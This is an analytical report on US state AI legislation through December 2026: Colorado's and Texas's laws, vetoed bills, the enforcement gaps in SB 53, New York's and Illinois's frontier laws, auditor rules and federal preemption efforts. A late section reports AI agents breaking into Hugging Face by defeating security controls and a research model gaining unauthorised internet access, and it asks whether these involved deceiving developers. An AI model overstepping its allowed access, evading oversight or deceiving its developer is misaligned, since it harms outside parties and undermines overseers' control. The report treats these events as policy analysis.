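The near-unanimous vote overstates how much the two parties agree about AI. A vote for the 2026 bill was also a vote to repeal the stricter law, which would otherwise have remained on the books. Even Republicans who wanted no AI law had good reason to vote yes, so the tally doesn't show how many would have supported the same text in a state without an existing AI law.

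Colorado's 2026 bill had much lighter requirements than the 2024 version, but supporters described both in nearly the same way, so new messaging did not win the votes either. Byte Back reported in 2024 that the drafters aimed to allow continued innovation while providing basic guardrails. Two years later, Senate President James Coleman, a co-sponsor, promised guardrails and "a vibrant business environment" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

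### Colorado's law at the end of 2026

The 2024 law never took effect. Its replacement became law on 14 May 2026, but its duties start on 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must adopt rules by that date. His department published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

Businesses said the timetable was too fast. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department had offered only a non-binding promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

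A lawsuit makes the start of enforcement uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law's rules on unintentional discrimination violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The state agreed to a pause, and under the court's order it cannot penalize companies for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

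According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the order requires xAI to file its request within 28 days of the final rules, whether those rules implement the original act or a replacement. Lawyers and reporters differ on whether the pause also applies to the new act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement of the new act as suspended, while *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) treats 1 January as the real start of compliance.

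### Texas moves from impact to intent

Texas began with a bill similar to Colorado's law. HB 1709, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced in December 2024, also drew on the European Union's AI Act. It would have regulated high-risk systems and required companies to assess the systems' impact and tell consumers when they were dealing with AI. Industry groups called it too burdensome, and it did not advance.

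Capriglione returned in March 2025 with HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The new bill dropped the impact assessments and private companies' duty to notify consumers. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, a month before Colorado's law was originally supposed to start.

The Texas act forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intention of:

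- inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime;
- violating constitutional rights;
- unlawfully discriminating against a protected group;
- producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes.

Much of the rest restricts how government uses AI. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI and may not use it to give citizens social scores.

The discrimination clause is the clearest difference from Colorado's 2024 law. If a Texas lender's software rejected one ethnic group twice as often as another, that gap alone would not violate the act. The Attorney General would have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate, and a company that relied on a vendor's software would rarely leave evidence of intent. Other civil rights laws still apply, but the act gives companies little reason to look for bias they did not intend.

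Supporters presented these limits as an advantage. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, said the act would give businesses clearer standards. EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, praised it for addressing concrete harms but wanted individuals to be able to sue. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governorship, so the bill did not need Democratic votes. Its passage is better evidence of what Texas Republicans would accept than of bipartisan agreement.

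### Sandboxes in Texas and Utah

The Texas act also created a regulatory sandbox. The state's Department of Information Resources can approve companies to test AI systems under state supervision for up to 36 months, during which the Attorney General may not pursue certain violations. A seven-member AI council oversees the programme but cannot write binding rules. Texas Appleseed, a nonprofit advocacy group, did not oppose the bill but worried that the council had too little authority over the sandbox.

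Utah had set up a similar programme in 2024 through its AI Policy Act. The act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax state rules for a company while it tests a product. The act also required businesses to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI if the customer asked. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to disclose it without being asked. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI Here* counts Utah as the first state with comprehensive AI legislation, ahead of Colorado, though the Utah act deals mainly with commercial communication.

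Sandboxes are easy for sponsors and companies to support because participation is voluntary. But their value depends on which rules they suspend. A start-up offering AI medical advice might gain a lot if licensing rules were suspended, while a company selling an ordinary hiring tool in Texas would gain little because the state's AI act requires so little of it.

### Vetoes and veto threats in Virginia and Connecticut

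Virginia came closest to enacting a broad AI law like Colorado's. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored HB 2094, which would have put duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. Democrats had narrow majorities in both chambers and passed the bill in February 2025, but Governor Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it the next month, citing the burden on small firms. Democrats were far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override the veto.

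In Connecticut, Maroney's SB 2 passed the state Senate on 24 April 2024 but never reached a vote in the House because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto it. Maroney tried again in 2025. The state's chief innovation officer warned legislators that year about the costs to business, and the bill failed.

By October, Connecticut's 2026 law, the CART Act, had begun to require employers to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to Mills. The state also has a new protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. But the disclosure duty falls far short of the duty of care in the text that Maroney shared with Colorado.

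### Do the differences explain the outcomes?

The broad bills differed from the frontier bills in whom they covered, whether they dealt with discrimination, and what they would have cost small firms. The table compares them.

| Bill | Businesses covered | Discrimination | Governor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | any developer or user of high-risk AI, with lighter duties for small users | includes unintended bias | Democrat, reluctant | replaced before it took effect |
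| Connecticut SB 2, 2024 | similar to Colorado | similar to Colorado | Democrat, threatened a veto | died |
| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | developers and users of high-risk AI | main concern | Republican, opposed | vetoed |
| Texas, 2025 | any developer or user, plus government | intentional only | Republican, supportive | in force |
| Colorado, 2026 | any developer or user, including nonprofits | no duty to prevent it | Democrat, supportive | duties start in 2027 |
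| California SB 1047, 2024 | a handful of developers | none | Democrat, opposed | vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | a handful of developers | none | Democrat, supportive | in force |

The number of businesses a law covers does not by itself explain how it fared. SB 1047 covered very few companies and was still vetoed. Colorado's 2026 law passed almost unanimously, although it still applies to businesses of every size and drops the 2024 law's partial exemption for small ones. Broad coverage seems to cause trouble mainly when the law also requires a lot of each company. The hospitals, schools and technology firms that accepted Colorado's new law will have to give notices and keep records, but not run a yearly bias assessment.

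Cost therefore explains more. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a similar California rule. The foundation is a libertarian group that opposes such laws, and the California rule applied to larger businesses, so the estimate is only a rough guide to Colorado. If 5,000 businesses each spent that much, the total would be $100 million, paid by employers, lenders and landlords in every legislative district. A frontier law might cost one developer far more than $20,000, but few legislators have a frontier developer in their district.

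Youngkin's objection also centered on small firms, and Polis complained that the exceptions for small deployers were narrow. Sponsors of frontier bills could point to thresholds that exempted such firms, but SB 1047 still failed.

Disagreement over discrimination rules explains the legislative votes better than it explains the vetoes. Colorado's House Republicans voted 16 to 2 against a bill about algorithmic bias, but most of them supported its replacement, which dropped the duty concerning bias. Texas Republicans accepted a ban on discrimination when it required proof of intent. Both cases fit the pattern in earlier AI bills, where the parties split over racial bias but not over disclosure. However, both bills also became much cheaper to comply with, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which change mattered. None of the governors who blocked a broad bill needed to worry about a lack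 of votes for it. In their public objections, Polis and Youngkin emphasised innovation and the cost of compliance.

A governor's party does not reliably predict whether they will resist an AI bill. Lamont, Polis, Newsom and Hochul are all Democrats who resisted bills from Democratic legislators, and between them they resisted both frontier and broad bills. Youngkin's veto does fit a partisan pattern. Governors have to answer for jobs and investment across the whole state, which may make them more receptive to warnings from business than a bill's sponsor is.

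The clearest common feature of the rejected bills is a duty to prevent harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophe, and Colorado's 2024 law used the same words about discrimination, but neither duty took effect. Their successors mainly require companies to explain what they do, although Colorado kept a qualified right to human review and Illinois added audits. This evidence suggests that what a bill required mattered more than whether it covered only frontier AI or AI more broadly.

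An agency can sometimes adopt rules that a legislature will not pass. California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that they go further than Colorado's law in one respect, because they generally require companies to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. They apply only to software that decides without human involvement, and they exempt most small firms. The agency issued them under an existing privacy law, so it did not need a new legislative majority or a governor's signature on a bill.

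Frontier laws have fared better than broad AI laws only in states run by Democrats. Republican-led Texas and Utah enacted broad AI laws with light requirements, but no Republican-led state has enacted a frontier law. Utah's legislators accepted an AI disclosure requirement for ordinary businesses in 2024. In 2026, they set aside a bill that would have required disclosures from a few frontier developers after the White House objected.

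## Can light-touch laws be enforced?

State attorneys general could easily prove a case against a developer that published no safety framework, but it would be much harder to catch one that published a good framework and quietly ignored it. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which the largest developers can earn in under an hour. Only SB 53 was in force in 2026, and by early December no fine or lawsuit under it had become public.

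### From violation to fine

Suppose a large developer promises in its safety framework that outside specialists will test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons before the model is released. In 2028, the company falls behind a rival and releases a model without the test. All three states require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the company has violated the law in each.

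Before officials can enforce these laws, someone has to notice a violation. None of the three acts provides for company inspections or gives officials a new power to demand test records. The company's transparency report must summarise how much outside evaluators took part, so an attentive reader might see if none did. If the report describes a test that never happened, probably only employees and the supposed testers would know.

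The evidence then has to reach the attorney general, who brings the case. A skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so the attorney general would probably hear about it from an employee or a journalist. Even when a developer reports an incident, the attorney general may not see the report. Only Illinois makes developers report to the attorney general directly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) only requires the office that receives reports to consider passing them on, and California's Office of Emergency Services may share its reports but does not have to.

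To investigate further, the attorney general would have to rely on powers in other state laws, such as the power to subpoena documents. Developers must keep the unredacted text of what they publish for five years, which helps investigators, but they have no general duty to keep the underlying test results.

In court, the attorney general would normally have to show that a violation was more likely than not. That is simple if the company's framework promises to commission an outside test before every release, because the attorney general would only have to show that the company skipped one. If the framework promises outside tests "where appropriate", the company could answer that it had judged a test unnecessary, and the case would probably fail.

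To penalize a company for a false statement about catastrophic risk, the state must prove that the statement was materially false or misleading. The company can defend itself by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith when it made the statement. For a late incident report, the state must prove when the company discovered the incident or, in New York and Illinois, when it knew enough to suspect one.

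If the state wins, the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was. The table compares the enforcement terms in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's amended act and the final Illinois text.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues for a fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York |
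| Violations that carry a fine | missing or deficient documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | same | same, plus failure to have an audit |
| Operating without registration | no registration system | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | same as New York |
| Right to cure | none | none | none |
| Lawsuits by the public under the act | none | expressly ruled out | expressly ruled out |
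| Lawsuits by whistleblowers under the act | yes | none | none |

The fines in the third row apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no fine under any of the acts.

The acts provide only fines for these violations. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a $1 million fine if a company skips a test it promised to run, but the act does not provide for a court order to run the test or withdraw the model. A court might still issue such an order under another law, since all three acts leave existing remedies in place.

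### Who else can go to court

People harmed by a frontier model cannot sue under these acts. They can still sue for negligence, and a published framework might help them show what precautions the developer knew it should take. Under New York's act, a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

California's whistleblowers are the exception. An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order against the company, and need only show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up, and its order stays in force while the company appeals. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to such orders and attorneys' fees. An employee seeking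 lost wages would therefore have to bring a claim under another law, which SB 53 allows.

Illinois's act bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but it rules out private lawsuits and sets no fine for retaliation. A safety researcher fired for warning the state would probably have to sue under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. This matters for enforcement because employees are the people most likely to know that a company has ignored its own framework.

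### No right to cure, but some safe harbours

None of the three laws gives developers a right to cure, though trade groups asked for one in California. A large developer that publishes its framework a week late has violated the law, even if it publishes before anyone complains.

The laws leave room for leniency. An attorney general can decide not to sue over a minor error, and any fine for one should be small. Developers may also amend an incident report when they learn more. In Illinois, a company that becomes a large developer after the audit duty begins has 90 days before that duty applies.

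The laws also contain safe harbours, which protect companies that meet certain conditions. One is the defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another lets a company meet an equivalent federal standard in place of some state duties, but a company that declares it will do so and then falls short violates state law. New York would still receive a copy of every incident report the company sent to federal officials.

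California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and the federal government. For example, if a defence contract forbade a company to disclose certain test results, SB 53 could not force the company to publish them. The exception covers only the conflicting duty, so the company would still need a framework.

### What a $1 million fine means to a large developer

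The smallest company subject to these fines has just over $500 million in annual revenue. A year has 8,760 hours, so it takes in about $57,000 an hour, and a $1 million fine equals roughly 17.5 hours of revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the sums look like this:

- **Revenue per hour:** $20 billion ÷ 8,760 = about $2.28 million.
- **A $1 million fine:** 0.005% of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes.
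- **A $3 million fine:** 0.015% of annual revenue, or about 79 minutes.

Suppose this company would gain $20 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model a week early. If it thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $200,000. The fine would have to be $100 million to cancel out the gain at those odds.

Repeated violations could cost more. If the company skipped the same test for ten models and a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million in California. In New York or Illinois it would be $28 million ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine), which is still only 0.14% of the company's revenue. The acts have no rule for counting a continuing breach, however, and a company would argue that one bad policy was one violation.

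Operating without registration costs less still. At $1,000 a day, a company would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million.

The fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since a court finding that a company misled the public about catastrophic risk could drive away customers and help people who sue it on other grounds. This is a guess, because no attorney general has brought a case yet.

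### The case that SB 53 is too weak to enforce

In November 2025 ARI, the advocacy group that considers SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, argued that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Officials must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, so the state risks enforcing the law only in "fairly egregious cases".

SB 53 also sets no minimum standard. If one developer promises an outside test of every model and misses one, while another promises only to consider risks as it sees fit and tests nothing, only the first has violated the law. A company worried about fines therefore has a reason to promise less. ARI adds that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market.

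A company can also withdraw a promise that becomes inconvenient, and the 30 days it has to publish the change may give it a defence after the fact. If it is accused of skipping a test on 1 March, it might argue that it had dropped the requirement internally on 28 February and still had weeks left to publish the new version. No court has ruled on that argument.

ARI criticized the use of SB 53 as a model for Congress, and part of its criticism applies less to a state law. For instance, it warned that a federal law would be hard to update, but acknowledged that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend its law. ARI also quoted Governor Newsom's own assessment that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

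ARI pointed to the RAISE Act as a better model, because at that time it would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. New York repealed that ban four months later, so most of the criticism now applies to its law too. New York does have one advantage over California, because its new office could use its rule-making power to require developers to submit their frameworks or explain what happened after an incident.

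Supporters reply that disclosure laws turn voluntary promises into duties. AEI argues that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Before SB 53, a company could publish an impressive safety framework and ignore it with little legal risk. Now the company could be fined for ignoring its framework, and again for falsely claiming to have followed it. A company with a careless plan also has to publish it, where customers, journalists and legislators can read it. ARI concedes that the law makes companies legally accountable for their commitments.

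Regulators should also learn from what developers send them. Summaries of internal risk assessments could show which dangers are growing, and incident reports could show which safeguards fail. The agencies in New York and Illinois must recommend any changes the law needs in their yearly reports. Legislators might then have the evidence to write a stricter law.

The reply answers the complaint about standards better than the complaint about checking. Publicity may shame a company out of publishing an empty framework, although even the best published frameworks scored poorly in the SaferAI rating that CSIS cited. But publicity cannot reveal a violation that the company hides. The California working group, whose report ARI quotes, itself concluded that transparency was not enough without independent verification. Regulators can also learn little from incident reports if the law defines "incident"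 so narrowly that companies rarely have to file one.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the only state that has tried to solve the problem of checking compliance by law. Its yearly audit begins in 2028. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the audit a significant step beyond California and New York.

DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, redactions and misleading statements, so the auditor has to check those as well. Incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor would examine whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, but the act does not clearly require the auditor to check whether the company reported them to the state on time.

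The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. According to the Illinois General Assembly, its report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
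- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The failings described in the report may be violations, although a bad report is not itself one. If the auditor writes that the company skipped a promised test, the Attorney General already has evidence for a case.

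The attorneys general of California and New York might also use the audits published under Illinois law. A company that uses one framework in all three states must follow it in each, so an Illinois audit could reveal a violation of the other two laws. These audits may provide much of the checking that California dropped from SB 53.

The audit does not make up for the lack of minimum standards. The auditor checks whether the company did what its framework and the law required, not whether its models are safe, so the careless developer from the earlier example could pass every year.

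A developer can also weaken an audit without breaking the law. The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, doesn't need a state official to approve its choice, and can hire a different one the next year. Few firms are likely to understand frontier models well enough to do the work, so an auditor might depend on one or two clients for much of its income. The act does not make clear whether such dependence counts as a financial interest.

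Developers may also impose security rules on auditors, such as requiring them to read documents on company premises, or banning copies and limiting notes. These rules protect valuable secrets, but auditors usually keep working papers to support their conclusions, and an auditor without them would struggle to defend a critical finding.

Redactions could hide the most useful details. The state agencies receive the same redacted report as the public. They can request access to the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that too. If officials have unredacted copies, the act exempts those copies from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

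### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one. CIO Dive noted that companies could already seek independent testing of their AI, so the laws mainly add a way to judge the quality of the testers.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, according to the legislative tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026).

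AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an AI audit covered by the law must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can investigate.

| | Illinois audit | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
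| Must developers hire an auditor? | yes, if they are large | no | no |
| Who may audit | a competent outside firm that the developer chooses | a designation for auditors who meet state criteria | anyone who registers |
| What becomes public | a summary and the redacted audit report | the criteria for designation | information about each auditor |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | none in the act | suspension or loss of designation | removal and referral to the Attorney General |
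| Starts | 1 January 2028 | criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

Under SB 813, a designated organisation must report yearly to the state on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance that could affect its independence. The report does not have to include what it found at any company. If nobody hires these organisations, SB 813 will provide no information about whether developers comply with SB 53.

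Developers have some reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the new standards counts as relevant evidence, though the court does not have to accept it as proof of good conduct. Passing an audit therefore does not give a company the immunity that a safe harbour would.

Both bills try to keep auditors independent. A designated organisation may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the company may not control it or tie the fee to the result. AB 1405 forbids an audit if the auditor has a business or personal interest that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgment.

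Legislators loosened one of these rules before passage. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official digest of the final version mentions only the general rule on conflicts and a ban on seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit. An auditor who hoped to join an AI company later could still be tempted to audit it leniently.

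The register also needs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, so the final cost may differ. Auditors will pay registration fees, but the agency can spend them only if the legislature appropriates the funds.

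Illinois's first audits could begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before its register opens. Developers will therefore have to choose their first auditors without the criteria or the register.

### The record to December 2026

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced no fine or lawsuit under it, and no investigation had become public. New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their laws, which start in 2027.

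This is weak evidence that companies complied. The state does not have to announce an investigation, so one may be under way. Violations may also have gone unnoticed, as ARI predicted.

The number of incident reports filed under SB 53 is unknown because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027. The Attorney General must produce a separate summary of whistleblower reports on the same schedule. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers. SB 53 creates no formal complaint process requiring the Attorney General to reply.

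It is also unclear how many people in California's two offices work on the law, or how much money they have for it. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of their offices. If New York's office cost $5 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $1 million a year, the same as the maximum fine for a first violation. These charges give the offices steadier funding than fines would, but neither state's act sets a minimum budget or staff size.

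Bonta apparently wants stronger powers. Newsweek reported that he is a sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27, the stricter bills of December 2026, and that he called AB 1 "vitally needed". AB 1's state-assigned evaluators and suspension orders would address two of the weaknesses described above. SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and to have the reports independently verified. Because Bonta enforces SB 53, his support for these bills is a fairly good sign that he finds that law inadequate, though attorneys general rarely oppose bills that would give them more power.

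### Did companies have to report the incidents of 2026?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the clearest public test of SB 53's reporting rule. Newsweek's account describes no injuries and no damage approaching $1 billion, so the attack probably counts as a critical safety incident only if it falls under the law's clause on deception.

That clause applies only if the model deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking into Hugging Face would not be enough, because Hugging Face did not develop the model.

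There is a good case that the attack met these conditions. Agents that can jointly defeat security controls and enter outside systems might one day cause a disaster, and the public learned of this ability only because the agents had used it. But an agent can get around a control without deceiving anyone, for example by using an access point that was left unsecured, whereas falsifying its activity log would be deception. Outsiders cannot tell whether these agents deceived anyone without the technical record, so Bauer-Kahan seems right to say that it is unclear whether the law required a report.

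OpenAI's pause in September raises the same problem. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Neither unwanted internet access nor a decision to pause requires a report by itself. If the model deceived OpenAI to get online and thereby showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company had to tell California within 15 days of discovering this. If it made that discovery on the day the pause began, the deadline was 5 October.

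SB 53 may have applied to both events in other ways. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight during internal use. If OpenAI failed to follow that part of its framework, it violated the law whether or not it had an incident to report. It also had to send the state a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally within three months.

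Nothing public shows whether OpenAI reported either event to California under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services could have a full report of both and would not have to disclose it. If its first summary lists no incidents for 2026, that would mean the office had reviewed no report of either event. If it lists one or two, the public may still not know which events they were, since the summary will leave out company names.

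## Can the federal government override these laws?

Congress can override the state frontier safety laws by passing a statute that clearly does so, but by early December 2026 it had not. The president cannot cancel them by executive order. The Trump administration can sue states, attach conditions to some grants and put pressure on legislators. So far, pressuring legislators has achieved more than the lawsuits or the threats over grants.

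### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can include an express preemption clause, which lists the kinds of state law the federal law displaces. Courts then only have to decide what the clause covers.

Even if a federal law doesn't say that it overrides state law, a court can still find that it does. This happens when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. None of these arguments is strong at present, because Congress has not imposed safety duties on frontier developers that a state law could conflict with.

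Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within five days and did not mention state law. New York requires a report within 72 hours. A company that met New York's deadline would also meet the federal one, so the two do not directly conflict. A court would then ask what Congress intended. If Congress meant five days as a minimum standard (a "floor"), New York's deadline would remain in force. If Congress wanted a single national deadline (a "ceiling"), New York's would probably be overridden. Much of the argument in Washington is about whether a federal AI law should be a floor or a ceiling.

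### Challenges under the Constitution

Opponents of a state AI law can also challenge it in court without any action by Congress. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state law may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce far more than the law's local benefits justify.

The frontier laws would probably pass that test. They treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and their main burden is paperwork. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states. California's proposed SB 27 would be easier to challenge, because its cap on frontier research might apply to a company's work in a Texas data centre.

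Developers could also argue that the laws' disclosure requirements violate their freedom of speech. Courts usually let states require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but they are more skeptical of laws that make a company give its opinion on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

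A summary of a model's catastrophic risks involves judgment, unlike its release date, so a developer could compare the summary to the social media reports. The state would answer that the summary is closer to a safety label because it describes the developer's own product and precautions. The state seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question for a frontier AI law.

Finally, Congress can offer states money on condition that they drop a law. The condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and it may not be so severe that states have no real choice. The Supreme Court applied the last limit in 2012, when it stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the programme.

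### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The president's power to issue one must come from the Constitution or a statute, and no statute lets the president repeal a state law. A California developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of an executive order would still be liable for fines under the state law.

An executive order can lead to other federal steps against a state law, though each can fail in court. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down the law, and an agency can write a regulation that preempts it if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. Officials can also withhold a grant, but generally only on conditions that Congress authorised.

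### The moratorium of 2025

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws with a budget bill. The version the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes most legislation requires, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about money. In June the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

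Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version of the moratorium with the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would endanger laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates how much senators liked state AI laws. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters had no reason to be on the losing side of a vote about children. Blackburn was defending Tennessee's laws on deepfakes and children, not California's on catastrophic risk. She has since proposed a federal AI law that, according to a summary from her office, would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and publish transparency reports, and would preempt state laws on the same subject.

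House leaders tried again in November 2025. They looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about a week after the defence bill attempt failed. It told federal officials to act against state AI laws in several ways:

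- The Justice Department would form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States with laws on that list could lose part of their broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state rules on AI output.
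- White House advisers would draft a national law that preempts state ones, but it would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI.

In recommendations published in March 2026, the advisers asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws and to keep states from regulating how companies develop AI. They also advised against creating a new federal regulator. The plan would have left frontier safety to existing agencies and the companies, while states kept most of their power over children's safety, fraud and the siting of data centres.

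### What followed from the order

Commerce's list was due by 11 March 2026. It may have been late, since Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it on 24 April as something the department "was due" to publish. There is no public sign that any state has lost money because of a frontier safety law.

The administration's main lawsuit concerns discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. On 24 April the Justice Department joined a suit that xAI had filed 15 days earlier against Colorado's 2024 AI law. According to the law firm Proskauer, this appears to be the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. Axios noted that Colorado's law was also the only state law the order named.

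It is unclear whether the case came from the new task force. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. The order had told the task force to use arguments about interstate commerce and federal preemption, but the department relied on equal protection instead. It objected in particular that the Colorado law exempts algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity or, in the department's words, "redress historic discrimination".

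That argument doesn't apply to the frontier laws, which have no rules about race or sex. Even a complete federal victory over Colorado would have little bearing on whether SB 53 is valid.

The order and the pressure that came with it had clearer effects on legislators, though not in every state. In Utah, a White House memo very probably stopped a Republican's frontier AI bill in February 2026. Colorado replaced its law in May, a month after xAI sued. AI Law Wiki (2026), a reference site, describes the replacement as a response to the lawsuit and the federal intervention. The suit may have hurried legislators along, but the governor was already seeking a milder law.

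New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, on condition that legislators weaken it. Despite the timing, the order is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes, because the new text followed California's law, which the administration also disliked. Illinois then enacted a law with stricter requirements than California's, and California's legislators proposed much stricter ones. Federal pressure seems to work best on Republicans, who have the most to lose from a quarrel with the White House, and on Democrats who already had doubts about a bill.

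### The coalition against preemption

Opposition to preemption has been more bipartisan than support for any frontier law. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium. In June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same. When preemption came up again in the defence bill that November, 36 attorneys general again objected.

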